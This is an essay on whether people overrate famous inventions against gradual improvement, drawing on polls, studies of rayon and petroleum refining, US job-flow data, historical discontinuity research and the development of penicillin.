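# Why people judge technological progress by famous breakthroughs and overlook gradual improvement

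## What the bias is and how it could be measured

Technological progress is growth in what people can make and do, and in how cheaply they can do it. Much of it comes from small changes that few people outside a trade hear about, and much of the benefit arrives only as a technology spreads beyond its first users. Yet when people talk about progress, they tend to list inventions such as the printing press, penicillin or the contraceptive pill. Visibility bias, if it exists, is the error of giving famous breakthroughs more weight in judging progress than their measured contribution warrants.

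People have been listing great inventions since at least 1913, when an American magazine ran an essay contest on the ten greatest of the previous quarter century, according to Scientific American's *What Are the 10 Greatest Inventions of Our Time?* (2013). Gallup asked Americans to name the greatest invention ever made in 1947 and again in 2005. Electricity came first both times, with 29% of answers in 1947 and 21% in 2005, according to Winseman's *Electricity Retains Power as Greatest Invention* (2005). It came first again when YouGov repeated the question in 2014. In 2013, The Atlantic asked 12 scientists, historians and technologists to help rank the fifty greatest breakthroughs since the wheel. The printing press, electricity and penicillin led the list, according to Northwestern University's *The 50 Greatest Breakthroughs Since the Wheel* (2013), and the contraceptive pill came 20th,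 according to Venture Valkyrie's *Best breakthrough since sliced bread or at least since the wheel*.

None of this shows a bias yet, because people who are asked to name inventions will name inventions. The 1913 contest accepted only patentable ones. Even Joel Mokyr, an Atlantic panellist and economic historian who has done much to explain why small improvements matter, supplied a list of ten great advances, published in Northwestern magazine's *Essential Innovations* (2014). Pew Research Center (2017) asked a more neutral question when it had about 2,000 Americans name the biggest improvement to life over the past 50 years. Technology made up 42% of answers, and medicine and health 14%. But Pew grouped the answers by field, so we can't tell whether a respondent was thinking of one device or decades of gradual improvement.

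### Breakthroughs, diffuse improvement and adoption

A breakthrough here means a single advance, with a date and a name, that gives people a new capability or a large jump in performance. Diffuse improvement is progress made through many small technical or organisational steps, few of them known outside the field. Adoption is the spread of an existing technology among users, and it can bring large gains without any new invention. For example, about 60% of Indonesian households now have a refrigerator, according to Human Progress, a website that argues that living standards are rising. The refrigerator is an old invention, and those households needed the money and electricity supply to use one.

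Economic historians use a related pair of terms that Mokyr introduced in *The Lever of Riches* (1990). Microinventions are "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques", while a macroinvention begins with "a radical new idea, without a clear precedent". *Innovation as economic history* (Nuvolari, 2026) explains that Mokyr thought macroinventions come largely by luck and respond only weakly to prices, whereas microinventions come steadily, respond to the market, and account for much of the ordinary rise in productivity.

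Macroinventions and breakthroughs overlap, but they aren't the same. *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero, 2021) distinguishes macroinventions by their novelty and their effect on later technology. A macroinvention doesn't have to work well at first. The economist Nathan Rosenberg wrote in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that new technologies typically arrive "in a very primitive condition". His example is ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, which was more than 100 feet long and needed 18,000 vacuum tubes to work at the same time.

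The line between large and small steps is also blurry. *Classifications of Innovations Survey and Future Directions* (2017) describes a continuum from incremental to radical innovation. Researchers testing for a bias therefore have to decide in advance where to draw the line, because moving it changes how much progress is credited to breakthroughs and how much to gradual improvement.

Mokyr drew his distinction to explain why income per head in England showed no persistent growth between 1300 and 1680, even though the country acquired technologies such as windmills and the printing press. *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to his Nobel prize, gives his answer. Macroinventions appeared occasionally, but no stream of improvements followed them. Microinventions, without new ideas to work on, soon ran into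 diminishing returns. In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (2011), Meisenzahl and Mokyr argue that Britain later escaped this stagnation partly because it had craftsmen who could adapt new machines until they were profitable. If that is right, growth depended on breakthroughs and small improvements together, and asking which of them "really" caused it is a bit like asking whether the length or the width causes the area of a field. One can still ask how much breakthroughs and small improvements each changed, and whether people judge those changes correctly.

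### Three meanings of contribution

Visibility bias can be stated as a testable claim that when people explain how a technology got better, the weight they give to breakthroughs (*W*) is greater than the breakthroughs' actual contribution (*C*). *W* is fairly easy to measure by asking people to divide 100 points among the causes of some gain. *C* is harder to measure because "contribution" can mean at least three things.

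An invention's contribution can mean its share of the measured gain in performance. If performance is measured by the number of calls a cable carries, for example, the invention's share is the part of the total increase that came with the invention itself. Calculated properly, the shares of the invention and all other improvements add up to 100%.

It can also mean counterfactual contribution, which is how much worse things would have been without the invention, given the substitutes people would have used. An invention may produce a large jump and still score close to zero if a rival was a few months from the same result. Estimates for penicillin and the pill both have to account for alternatives, since neither was the only option.

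Or it can mean enabling contribution, the later improvements that the invention made possible. Rosenberg recounts that Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered in communications. In 1966, several years after the laser's invention, the best transatlantic telephone cable carried 138 conversations at once, and the laser had added nothing to that number. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, in 1988, carried 40,000, and the cables of the early 1990s carried nearly 1.5 million. On this measure, the laser's share of the gain was nil at the time of its invention, but its enabling contribution was huge. In his Nobel lecture, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Mokyr also credits lasers with helping to detect gravitational waves and analyse rocks on Mars.

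Enabling contributions can add up to far more than 100%, however. The laser was of little use to telephone companies without glass fibre, and the new cables combined the two. If removing either would have removed most of the gain, then most of the gain can be credited to each. One person might credit the laser with 90% and another might credit the fibre with 90%, and both might be right. Counterfactual contributions can overlap in the same way.

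*A Dynamic Network Approach to Breakthrough Innovation* (2012) offers a partial measure of enabling contribution. It calls a breakthrough "amplifying" when it raises the rate at which later innovations use the components it was built from, and "disrupting" when it lowers that rate. The measure is partial because it tracks use of those older components but not use of the breakthrough itself.

Counting improvements does not measure any of these quantities. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied more than 6.8 million attempts at some 6,700 tasks, from finding better superconductors to driving faster laps in Formula 1. In their model, each attempt is either a radical reset or a refinement of the current best. After *n* attempts, the number of records set by refinements grows in proportion to *n*/ln *n*, while the number set by resets grows only in proportion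 to ln *n*. For a thousand attempts, those expressions come to about 145 and 7. But the model also assumes that resets vary in performance by more than all the accumulated refinements do, and each new frontier opens up a "runway" of further small gains. A count of records doesn't measure how large each improvement was or show what made it possible.

### A worked example, and why it uses logarithms

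Suppose that a breakthrough raises a machine's performance by 50% at a stroke, and that small improvements then add 3% a year for 30 years. The small improvements compound to a factor of about 2.43, so performance over the whole period multiplies by

1.5 × 1.03³⁰ ≈ 3.64.

If we use subtraction to calculate how much of that improvement came from the breakthrough, the answer depends on when the breakthrough happened. Performance rises from 1 to 3.64, a gain of 2.64. If the breakthrough comes first, it lifts performance from 1 to 1.5, which is 19% of the gain. If it comes last, it lifts performance from 2.43 to 3.64, which is 46%. The breakthrough multiplies performance by 1.5 in both cases, and the machine ends up equally good, but the breakthrough's share of the gain is more than twice as large when it comes last.

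Logarithms solve this problem because they turn multiplication into addition:

ln 3.64 ≈ ln 1.5 + 30 × ln 1.03
1.292 ≈ 0.405 + 0.887

The logarithmic share of a step is the logarithm of that step divided by the logarithm of the whole. Here it is 0.405 ÷ 1.292, or about 31%. The order of the steps doesn't change their shares, and the shares add up to 100%. Economists plot growth on logarithmic axes for a similar reason. Equal percentage gains then take up equal heights, and a straight line means a constant rate of growth.

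The breakthrough's 31% share still depends on the period measured. Its share is 58% after ten years and 22% after 50. Someone who says the breakthrough accounted for most of the progress may just have a shorter period in mind.

Logarithms are sometimes the wrong tool. Suppose one treatment cuts deaths from a disease from 100 per thousand patients to 10, and later refinements cut them from 10 to 1. Each is a tenfold improvement, so each has a logarithmic share of one half. But the treatment saved 90 lives per thousand and the refinements saved 9. A person who gives the treatment most of the credit is counting lives, which seems reasonable. Logarithmic shares suit quantities that grow by compounding, like speed, yield or computing power, but for lives saved, subtraction is often closer to what people care about.

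The other two questions give different answers for the same machine, even with the same performance record. If the older design had run out of improvements, so that the 3% a year was available only on the new one, the breakthrough's logarithmic share would still be 31%, but its enabling contribution would be the entire gain. Iyigun (2000), in *Technology Life-Cycles and Endogenous Growth*, builds a ceiling of this sort into a model of economic growth. A new technology begins at about 37% of its potential productivity and approaches the ceiling with practice, and if nobody invents anything further, growth eventually falls to zero. If, in addition, a rival would have produced the same breakthrough two years later, a world without the original inventor would be only about 6% behind at the end of the 30 years.

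The British Industrial Revolution may be a real example of the first two figures differing. Nuvolari and colleagues report that historians now generally see the faster productivity growth from the early 1820s as the delayed effect of macroinventions from the second half of the eighteenth century, which first needed decades of refinement through microinventions. Someone who measured only the jump at the time of invention would have found a fairly small one.

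### Bias or convenient label

People may use famous inventions as convenient names for broader technologies, which could explain the lists without anybody making a mistake. Gallup's leading category covered electricity, electric light and electrical appliances. That answer stands for generators, wiring, many appliances and decades of adoption. "Automobile" and "computer", with 13% and 11% of answers in 2005, are similarly broad, and a person who says "penicillin" may mean antibiotics in general. If people are using the names this way, the polls haven't shown that *W* is too high, because they haven't measured *W*.

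To show a bias, a researcher would have to ask a question that has a right answer. The researcher could give people the machine's record, tell them that the yearly improvements would have happened anyway, and ask how good the machine would have been without the breakthrough. The answer is 2.43 times its starting level. If people reliably guess much lower, they are undervaluing the small steps, and confusion about the word "contribution" can't explain the error. They may just be bad at estimating compound growth, so the researcher would also want a version in which the steady gains have a famous name and the jump has none. If people instead name the breakthrough first and then calculate the answer correctly, the label explanation is the better one.

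Another experiment could describe the same total gain in two ways. Half the participants would read that performance tripled through one named invention, and the other half that it tripled through forty modifications by anonymous engineers. If the first group thinks more progress took place, the difference is due to fame rather than the size of the gain. Few experiments of this kind deal with technology, and much of the relevant psychology comes from judgements about other things.

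Another test is to ask people what they expect, because a label alone shouldn't change their predictions. The mathematician Eric Weinstein once asked, if you ignore fashion and computer screens, "how do you know you're not in 1973?" Human Progress replies that small gains compound. If batteries improve by 2% a year, energy production by 1.5% and the energy efficiency of steelmaking by 2%, a battery-powered steel device gets a little over 5% better each year. The article gives the doubling time as 15 years, but 13 is closer. Progress outside computing may really have slowed, so Weinstein's question alone isn't evidence of a bias. If people still saw stagnation after looking at performance figures that showed steady gains, that would be evidence.

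All these tests need an estimate of *C* that doesn't itself depend on fame, which historical data often can't provide. Nuvolari and colleagues scored 13,070 English patents from 1700 to 1850 by counting how often each patent, or its inventor, appeared in the engineering and legal literature of the time, in modern reference books and in biographical dictionaries. This is a sensible way to find the inventions that experts consider important, but it is nearly circular as a test of visibility bias, because the many improvements that were overlooked get low scores for that very reason. *A New Classification of Technologies* (2017) describes single incremental innovations as extremely important for productivity, but says they may "pass unnoticed and unrecorded". The patent-based measure in Kellogg Insight's *How Much Does Innovation Drive Economic Growth?* looks more promising, since it predicted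 both firms' profits and watershed inventions, but it too misses whatever nobody patented. The safest measure is a long record of the technology's own performance, in units such as calls per cable, because it includes the effect of every small step, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

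## How much technical progress comes from small improvements

Few technologies have long performance records, and fewer still have records that show what caused each gain. Two of the most detailed cover rayon and gasoline production in the United States. In both, improvements to existing methods seem to have contributed more to the gains than new methods did.

### Rayon and gasoline

Hollander (1965), in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, asked why rayon, an artificial textile fibre, became cheaper to make. The chemical company DuPont gave him thirty years of cost records from several plants and let him question staff who knew the work. He estimated that a very high proportion of the gain in efficiency came from changes in technique rather than larger scale. The study is usually cited for the finding that minor technical changes together produced about 80% of the fall in unit costs. Knight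 reached a similar view of computers in 1963, crediting their progress to "a multitude of small improvements".

However, Hollander's 80% figure leaves out the invention of rayon, because cost records begin only once a product exists. The figure also depends on where he drew the line between major and minor changes. And if some of the minor changes worked only on machinery introduced by a major change, those savings could also be credited to the major change.

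Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, studied cracking, which splits the large molecules in heavy oil into smaller ones that car engines can burn. Refiners introduced nine commercially successful cracking processes from 1913 onwards. Enos divided the history of each into two phases. The alpha phase runs from the invention to the first commercial plant. The beta phase covers what happens afterwards, as firms build larger units, borrow advances from other industries and learn to run the equipment better. For four of the processes he worked out the inputs needed per 100,000 ton-miles of transport. The figures for labour were:

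| Process | Man-hours at introduction | Man-hours after improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Burton | 56.0 (1913) | 9.1 (1922) |
| Tube and Tank | 12.3 (1922) | 4.4 (1938) |
| Houdry | 4.7 (1938) | no figure |
| Fluid | 0.8 (1942) | 0.4 (1955) |

Labour fell by a factor of 140. Improvements to the Burton, Tube and Tank, and Fluid processes cut it by factors of about 6.2, 2.8 and 2, which multiply to about 34. Switching from each process to the next supplied the remaining factor of about 4. On a logarithmic scale, improvements account for 72% of the reduction and the new processes for 28%. By the same calculation, improvements account for about 80% of the saving in fuel and nearly all of the saving in raw material. Enos concluded, more cautiously, that improving the processes (the beta phase) was as significant as introducing them (the alpha phase).

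The table also shows that a new process can look unimpressive at first. The first Tube and Tank plants needed more labour than the Burton plants they replaced, because refiners had spent nine years improving the Burton process. The Houdry process, the first practical way to crack oil with a catalyst, also started slightly behind. The Fluid process needed far less labour than Houdry's, but more than twice as much fuel. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, it was no more profitable than existing processes in 1942, and its potential emerged only through fifty years of improvements, none of which equalled "the genius of the concept".

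These shares could be wrong in either direction. They may understate the contribution of breakthroughs because they start from the first Burton plant, which leaves out whatever Burton's process gained over having no cracking at all. They also count an advance that refiners borrowed from another industry as an improvement, even if it was a breakthrough in that industry. But the alpha phase itself includes many small steps, so some of the progress credited to breakthroughs was gradual. The eleven inventions behind the nine processes took 11 years on average to reach a commercial plant, and engineers spent much of that time solving design problems. Enos also had no figure for the improved Houdry process, so any labour it saved between 1938 and 1942 is credited to the Fluid process. Because he chose only successful processes, his numbers don't show whether a refiner should pursue a radical idea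 or more small improvements.

### What job flows suggest about the whole economy

The evidence on rayon, gasoline and DuPont covers only two industries and one company. In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016) tried to explain productivity growth across almost the whole US private economy from 1983 to 2013. They distinguished three sources of growth. A firm can improve a product it already sells, improve on another firm's product and take over the market (which economists call creative destruction), or create a new kind of product.

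No dataset records which of these happened for every product in the country, so the economists inferred it from changes in employment. Many jobs move at once when a firm takes over a rival's product, while a firm that improves its own product usually grows modestly. If all innovation were creative destruction, many firms would suddenly expand or collapse, and few would make small adjustments. If firms only improved their own products, none would close, and in the economists' simulation none shrank by more than about 25% in five years.

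Actual employment fell between these extremes. About a third of job creation came from firms that grew to less than three times their earlier size over five years, which is too much small growth for creative destruction alone. Closures pointed the same way. Large firms employed about 16 times as many people as small ones on average. In the simplest model of pure creative destruction, a firm closes only when it loses all its products, so a firm that size would almost never close. In fact about 6% of large firms closed each year, compared with about 8% of small ones. Garcia-Macia and colleagues adjusted their model until it came as close as possible to ten such facts, and then calculated how much growth each source had supplied:

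| Source of growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms improving their own products | 59% | 64% | 73% |
| Creative destruction | 28% | 28% | 23% |
| New kinds of product | 13% | 9% | 5% |

It is tempting to read the first row as the share of small improvements, but it isn't that. A drug company that replaces its best-selling medicine with one that works ten times better has improved its own product. A shop that takes a rival's customers by being slightly cheaper has engaged in creative destruction. The model can't tell us which source involves larger steps, because it assumes that they are equally large on average. The growth from each is:

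own improvement = λ × (*s*^(σ−1) − 1)
creative destruction = δ × (*s*^(σ−1) − 1)

Here λ is the chance that a product's owner improves it within five years, δ is the chance that another firm does, *s* is the average factor by which an improvement raises quality, and σ measures how readily customers switch between products. The part in brackets is the same in both lines, so the split between the first two rows depends only on how often each event happens. For 1983–1993 the estimates were 69% for λ and 31% for δ, which puts own improvement ahead by a little more than two to one. The average improvement was only 7.5%, but that average covers all products and could include a few very large steps.

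The split also depends on how one measures a firm's growth. A firm that invents a labour-saving machine may produce more without hiring anyone, so Garcia-Macia and colleagues replaced actual employment with the employment that each firm's productivity would predict. Creative destruction then supplied 49% of growth in 2003–2013 and own improvement 41%. Measuring job changes over one year instead of five moved the split the other way, to 11% for creative destruction and 83% for own improvement. The model also assumes that innovation causes every rise and fall in employment among firms in the same industry, although firms also shrink because of bad management or a lost lawsuit. The results are reasonable evidence that existing firms do much of the improving, but weak evidence about how big the improvements are.

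### The search for sudden jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that uses history to study how AI might develop, measured the size of steps more directly in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). The researchers searched 38 technological trends for sudden jumps. They extended each trend's past as a straight line or an exponential curve, and scored each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled.

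Explosives give the clearest example. Over about a thousand years, their strength relative to TNT rose from roughly 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached about 4,500. A rise of that size would have taken some 5,600 years at the earlier percentage rate of growth, or about three million years if growth had been linear. Either estimate makes the jump "large" by AI Impacts' standard, which was more than a century of progress at the earlier rate.

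Sometimes the choice of curve does matter. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, putting it around 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend. But the size of warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing along an even steeper curve, and by that trend the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Partly because of such problems, Grace also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

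Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 16% when measured on a logarithmic scale. In trends with at least one such jump, they accounted for 38%.

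The 14% is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose many of its trends after somebody suggested that they contained a jump. For the same reason, Grace calls a different figure, the 32% of trends with a large robust jump, an upper bound at best.

The 14% figure is an upper bound only for jumps worth more than a century of progress. Five other events were robust and worth between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 departed from their trends by at least ten years, but the trends were too noisy or short for Grace to be confident about those events. Some of these 53 events may well have been breakthroughs, so we can't conclude that small improvements supplied the other 86%.

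A jump may also contribute little that anyone wants. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its cargo holds, and it lost money for years before its owners sold it to lay telegraph cable. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, compared with about one mile for the previous record AI Impacts could find, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. The telegraph cable of 1858 worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. When Grace included the less certain cases, trends in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other measures. It is much easier for one builder to double the length of a product than to double the output of an industry.

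The first non-stop Atlantic flight shows how small improvements can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919, Alcock and Brown's plane crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. If the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range, its speed would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. The 1919 flight is one enormous step in the record of Atlantic crossings, but it followed 16 years of gradual progress in aeroplanes, so a historian could call it either a breakthrough or the result of diffuse improvement.

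AI Impacts also gives a rough check on whether the famous inventions are the ones that produced the jumps. Nuclear weapons clearly did. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which removed seeds from cotton and which many people credit with transforming the industry, is a weaker example. Grace's best guess is that it caused a moderate jump in the amount of cotton a person could clean in a day, but two obscure earlier gins seem to have caused larger ones. American cotton production was already rising at the same rapid rate before Whitney, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years after his gin. The printing press, which led The Atlantic's list of breakthroughs, caused no clear jump in progress on either the price or the number of books, though the number grew faster afterwards. AI Impacts found no jump from penicillin in its study of syphilis.

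Grace concludes that the popular importance of inventions is only loosely connected to measured jumps. We'd expect this if visibility bias exists, but the check was informal, and the early data on cotton gins are sparse and unreliable. A famous invention without a jump also isn't necessarily overrated. The printing press, for example, may have earned its fame through the faster growth that followed.

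### Why breakthroughs may deserve more credit

Someone who thinks breakthroughs deserve their fame could accept all these numbers and reply that a breakthrough matters more for the later improvements it makes possible than for its immediate gains. The Tube and Tank process, for example, slightly reduced labour productivity at first, but refiners could then keep improving it for 16 years, when they may already have run out of ways to improve the Burton process.

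AI Impacts found some support for this view. In 15 of its 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are one example. After their discovery in 1911, the highest temperature at which any of them worked rose slowly for 75 years, and physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit. This was only a little above the trend, but the ceramic belonged to an unexpected family of materials. Another member of the family passed 90 kelvin a year later, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

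Suppose, for example, that a technology has been improving by 1% a year. A breakthrough raises its performance by 20% and also lets engineers improve it by 4% a year for the next 50 years. Measured logarithmically, the initial jump accounts for only about 9% of the gain over those years. But if progress would otherwise have continued at 1% a year, the breakthrough made about 77% of the gain possible. If most breakthroughs work like this, they could be responsible for most progress even with an average share of 14%.

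It is unclear whether the jumps caused the faster growth. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, and it includes jumps that weren't robust. In some cases, a causal link looks doubtful. The intensity of the brightest artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until argon flashes produced a jump in 1943, and then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years. Most of the later progress came from lasers, a different technology. Heavy spending could also cause both the jump and the growth. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and spending on that scale would probably speed up most fields. Still, 14 out of 15 is hard to dismiss, and the superconductor case looks like a real example of one discovery leading to others.

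Patents could provide a broader test. Kelly, Papanikolaou, Seru and Taddy use text analysis to find breakthrough patents. If an invention introduces new language that later inventors adopt, it has probably influenced them, whether or not it worked well at first. This kind of evidence comes closer to measuring enabling contribution than records of costs or speeds can. But like other patent measures, it misses much of what Enos placed in the beta phase, such as skill in running a plant.

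A similar dispute about science has produced more data. The Ortega hypothesis is that major discoveries rest on a mass of modest work by ordinary researchers. It is named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote that "fabulously mediocre" men had done much to advance experimental science, although he probably thought geniuses mattered more. The Newton hypothesis is that leading scientists build mainly on the work of other leading scientists, as Isaac Newton suggested when he said he stood on the shoulders of giants.

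Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) tested the two hypotheses in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, using about 870,000 papers from 2003 and the nearly ten million references in them. If Ortega was right, the most cited papers should cite middling papers as often as ordinary papers do. But in the life, health, physical and social sciences, papers in the top 1% for citations cited earlier top-1% papers more often than other papers did, and middling ones less often.

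To check whether authors were citing famous papers because they were famous, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for the authors citing them to know how famous they would become. The results barely changed, which makes it harder to explain away the evidence for the Newton hypothesis as visibility bias. The check doesn't rule out that authors favoured well-known colleagues or prestigious journals, or that researchers in large programmes mostly cited one another.

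Citations may miss the kind of work the Ortega hypothesis is about. Scientists rarely cite the technician who made an instrument reliable or the many people who refined a standard method. MacRoberts and MacRoberts compared papers with the earlier work that had influenced them and found that the papers cited less than 30% of it, according to *How Does Knowledge Come By?* (2017). If the uncited work is mostly obscure, citation counts will favour the Newton hypothesis even if the Ortega hypothesis is true. Bornmann and colleagues also point out that even the top papers cited a fair amount of middling research, and nobody knows whether their authors could have managed without it. Their study is also about scientific papers, and a refinery may depend more on routine improvement than physics research does.

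Even if breakthroughs matter as much as the Newton hypothesis implies, the people who made them may have mattered less. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) used citation data to look for papers that did the same job, and found that breakthroughs tend to be made independently more than once. The history of cracking looks similar. Adams, Dubbs and Ellis each thought of a continuous process in about 1909, the Cross brothers had the idea by 1915, and four continuous processes were in commercial use by 1922. If any one of these inventors had been missing, refiners would have had much the same technology at much the same time. The idea of continuous cracking could therefore have made a very large enabling contribution even though each inventor's counterfactual contribution was small.

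### Whether there are two kinds of step at all

Hollander's 80% and AI Impacts' 14% both depend on the choice of how large a step must be to count as major. Some people think there is no natural cutoff because the sizes of steps follow a power law, meaning that steps become steadily rarer as they get larger, with no gap between the large and small ones. In a simple version called Zipf's law, the second-largest step is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size of the largest, and so on.

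Suppose that a technology improved through 100 steps whose sizes, measured in logarithms, follow Zipf's law. If only the largest step counts as a breakthrough, the other 99 account for 81% of the progress. If the ten largest count, the other 90 account for 44%. Two researchers who agree on the size of every step could therefore disagree about whether small improvements or breakthroughs contributed more, because they define a breakthrough differently.

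Steps might follow this pattern because technologies build on one another. If one basic technology supports three others, each of which supports three more, each of which supports another three, there are 40 technologies on four levels. An improvement benefits the technology itself and everything that relies on it. If people improve each technology once, the 27 most specialised improvements benefit one technology each, a total of 27. The nine on the next level benefit four each, a total of 36. The three below them benefit 13 each, a total of 39, and the most basic improvement benefits all 40. Most improvements are tiny and one is huge, but each level contributes a similar amount. With more levels and branches, the pattern gets very close to Zipf's law.

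The model overstates the contribution of basic technologies because it assumes that their benefits spread automatically. Better lithography, the technique for printing circuits on silicon, doesn't make computers faster until engineers redesign processors to use it. Much of that redesign consists of small improvements, which the model counts as part of lithography's contribution.

There is little direct evidence of how much technical progress comes from small improvements. Anderson and Tushman published productivity data for glass-container manufacturing in 1990. The data include many medium-sized improvements, and when the improvements are ranked, their sizes fall off roughly as a power law predicts. But one industry has too few improvements to distinguish a power law from other lopsided distributions. Van Raan took a similar view of science in 2000, writing that "there are mostly smaller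 and only rarely big breakthroughs" (quoted in *Identifying potential breakthrough publications using refined citation analyses*, 2015). His model still gives big breakthroughs a special role, because each research field begins with an important one.

Garcia-Macia and colleagues also assume, in their model of the economy, that the sizes of improvements follow a power law. With their figures for 1983–1993, only about one improvement in 500 raises a product's quality by more than half. But because they chose the shape of the distribution in advance and set its steepness to match average growth, this result can't show how common very large steps are. Yin and Wang's model, by contrast, uses two distinct processes, refinement and radical reset. Grace lists the distribution of step sizes among the questions that AI Impacts had yet to answer.

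Even if the sizes of inventions followed a power law perfectly, there would only be no clear line between large and small ones. Mokyr's distinction, which is based on how new the idea is, would still hold. The Tube and Tank process, for example, used continuous cracking, which was a new idea, yet refiners needed about a third more labour when they adopted it in 1922 in place of the improved Burton process.

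## What penicillin did, and what its later improvement did

Penicillin is near the top of most lists of great inventions. It is a good case for checking whether fame matches contribution, because the steps in its development have known dates and death records show what happened once patients could get it.

### From a mouldy dish to deep tanks

On 3 September 1928, the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming returned from holiday to his London laboratory and found mould on a dish of *Staphylococcus*, a bacterium that causes boils and abscesses. No bacteria were growing near the mould. His assistants tried to isolate the substance responsible, penicillin, but it was unstable and they got only crude solutions. Other chemists also failed to purify it. Fleming's 1929 paper mentioned medical uses only in passing. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, the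 substance seemed useful mainly to bacteriologists, for separating one kind of bacteria from another. *Penicillin and syphilis* (Grace, 2015) mentions a list of people who had seen mould prevent infection before Fleming did but hadn't followed it up.

Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford began serious work on purifying penicillin in 1939. Norman Heatley, a biochemist on the team, extracted it from the mould's broth into a solvent and then back into water. The team needed up to 500 litres of broth a week, so they grew the mould in baths, bedpans and milk churns. In 1940 they showed that penicillin protected mice from deadly bacteria. In February 1941 they gave it to Albert Alexander, a policeman who was dying of an infection that had started with a scratch. He improved greatly within days, but the supply ran out and he died.

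By then the Oxford team had good reason to think the drug worked, but they couldn't make enough of it. Florey and Heatley took the problem to the United States that summer and ended up at a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Andrew Moyer, who worked there, got more penicillin by changing the sugar in the broth. He then added corn-steep liquor, a by-product of milling corn, and the yield rose tenfold. Adding the liquor was routine at the laboratory, which had been looking for a use for it and tried it in nearly all its fermentation work.

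The Oxford mould grew only on the surface of the broth. Growing it throughout a large, stirred tank would have been much more efficient, but the Oxford strain produced only traces of penicillin that way. The Peoria staff tested other strains and received soil samples from around the world. The best mould came from a cantaloupe in a Peoria fruit market, and researchers elsewhere used X-rays and ultraviolet light to produce better mutants of it.

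Drug companies still had to make the tanks work. Bubbling air through the broth caused heavy foaming until Squibb found an additive that prevented it. Engineers designed new cooling and stirring systems. Purification could destroy two-thirds of the penicillin, and freeze-drying eventually gave the best results. Pfizer opened the first large deep-tank plant in March 1944.

### Yields, prices and credit

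American companies made 21 billion units of penicillin in 1943, 1,663 billion in 1944 and 133,229 billion in 1949, according to the American Chemical Society. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949. The USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin* gives a price of $0.55 per dose by 1946. If a dose was 100,000 units, about two-thirds of the fall, measured logarithmically, came in the first three years.

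The first syphilis patients to receive penicillin, in 1943, got 1.2 million units each. At that dose, the drug for one patient would have cost $240 in 1943 and under $1.20 in 1949, and a year's American output would have treated about 17,500 people in 1943 and 111 million in 1949. Doctors later used larger doses, and wartime scarcity may have pushed up the 1943 price. Even so, almost all of the fall in price and growth in supply came after the Oxford team had shown that penicillin worked.

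Researchers kept improving the mould for decades. They exposed it to radiation or chemicals that damage DNA, kept the mutants that made the most penicillin, and repeated the process. Umemura and Tamano (2022) report in *How to improve the production of peptidyl compounds in filamentous fungi* that production rose more than a thousandfold over the wild mould. With better fermentation too, manufacturers have reached 40 to 50 grams per litre.

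Salo, Ries and colleagues (2015), in *Genomic mutational analysis of the impact of the classical strain improvement program*, compared strains from different stages of this work. The cantaloupe mould made 4 milligrams of penicillin per gram of dried mould, a later strain from Wisconsin made 20, and a modern industrial strain made 95. This 24-fold gain leaves out any benefit from growing more mould in each tank. The modern strain had picked up more than 2,000 mutations, and Salo and colleagues think only a minority of them helped. The improvement was spread over many steps, and companies have kept many of them secret.

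Most of the public credit went to the start of this history. In May 1944, two months after Pfizer's plant opened, TIME ran a cover story about Fleming. A church near his laboratory has a stained-glass window of him at work. *The Contribution of Medical Care to Mortality Decline* (Mackenbach, 1996) suggests that the window may illustrate the almost religious role of medicine in modern society. Fleming, Florey and Chain shared a Nobel Prize in 1945, but Heatley got no share. Moyer entered the Inventors Hall of Fame, and a plaque from 1999 honours the Peoria laboratory and five companies, but few people outside the field know about either honour.

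Fleming's contribution was very large, since nobody could have improved penicillin before someone found it. But patients also needed the Oxford purification, and in the decade before it, Fleming's discovery cured almost nobody. The use of corn-steep liquor was also a breakthrough, yet it is obscure. In this case, fame seems to have depended more on who came first than on how large the step was.

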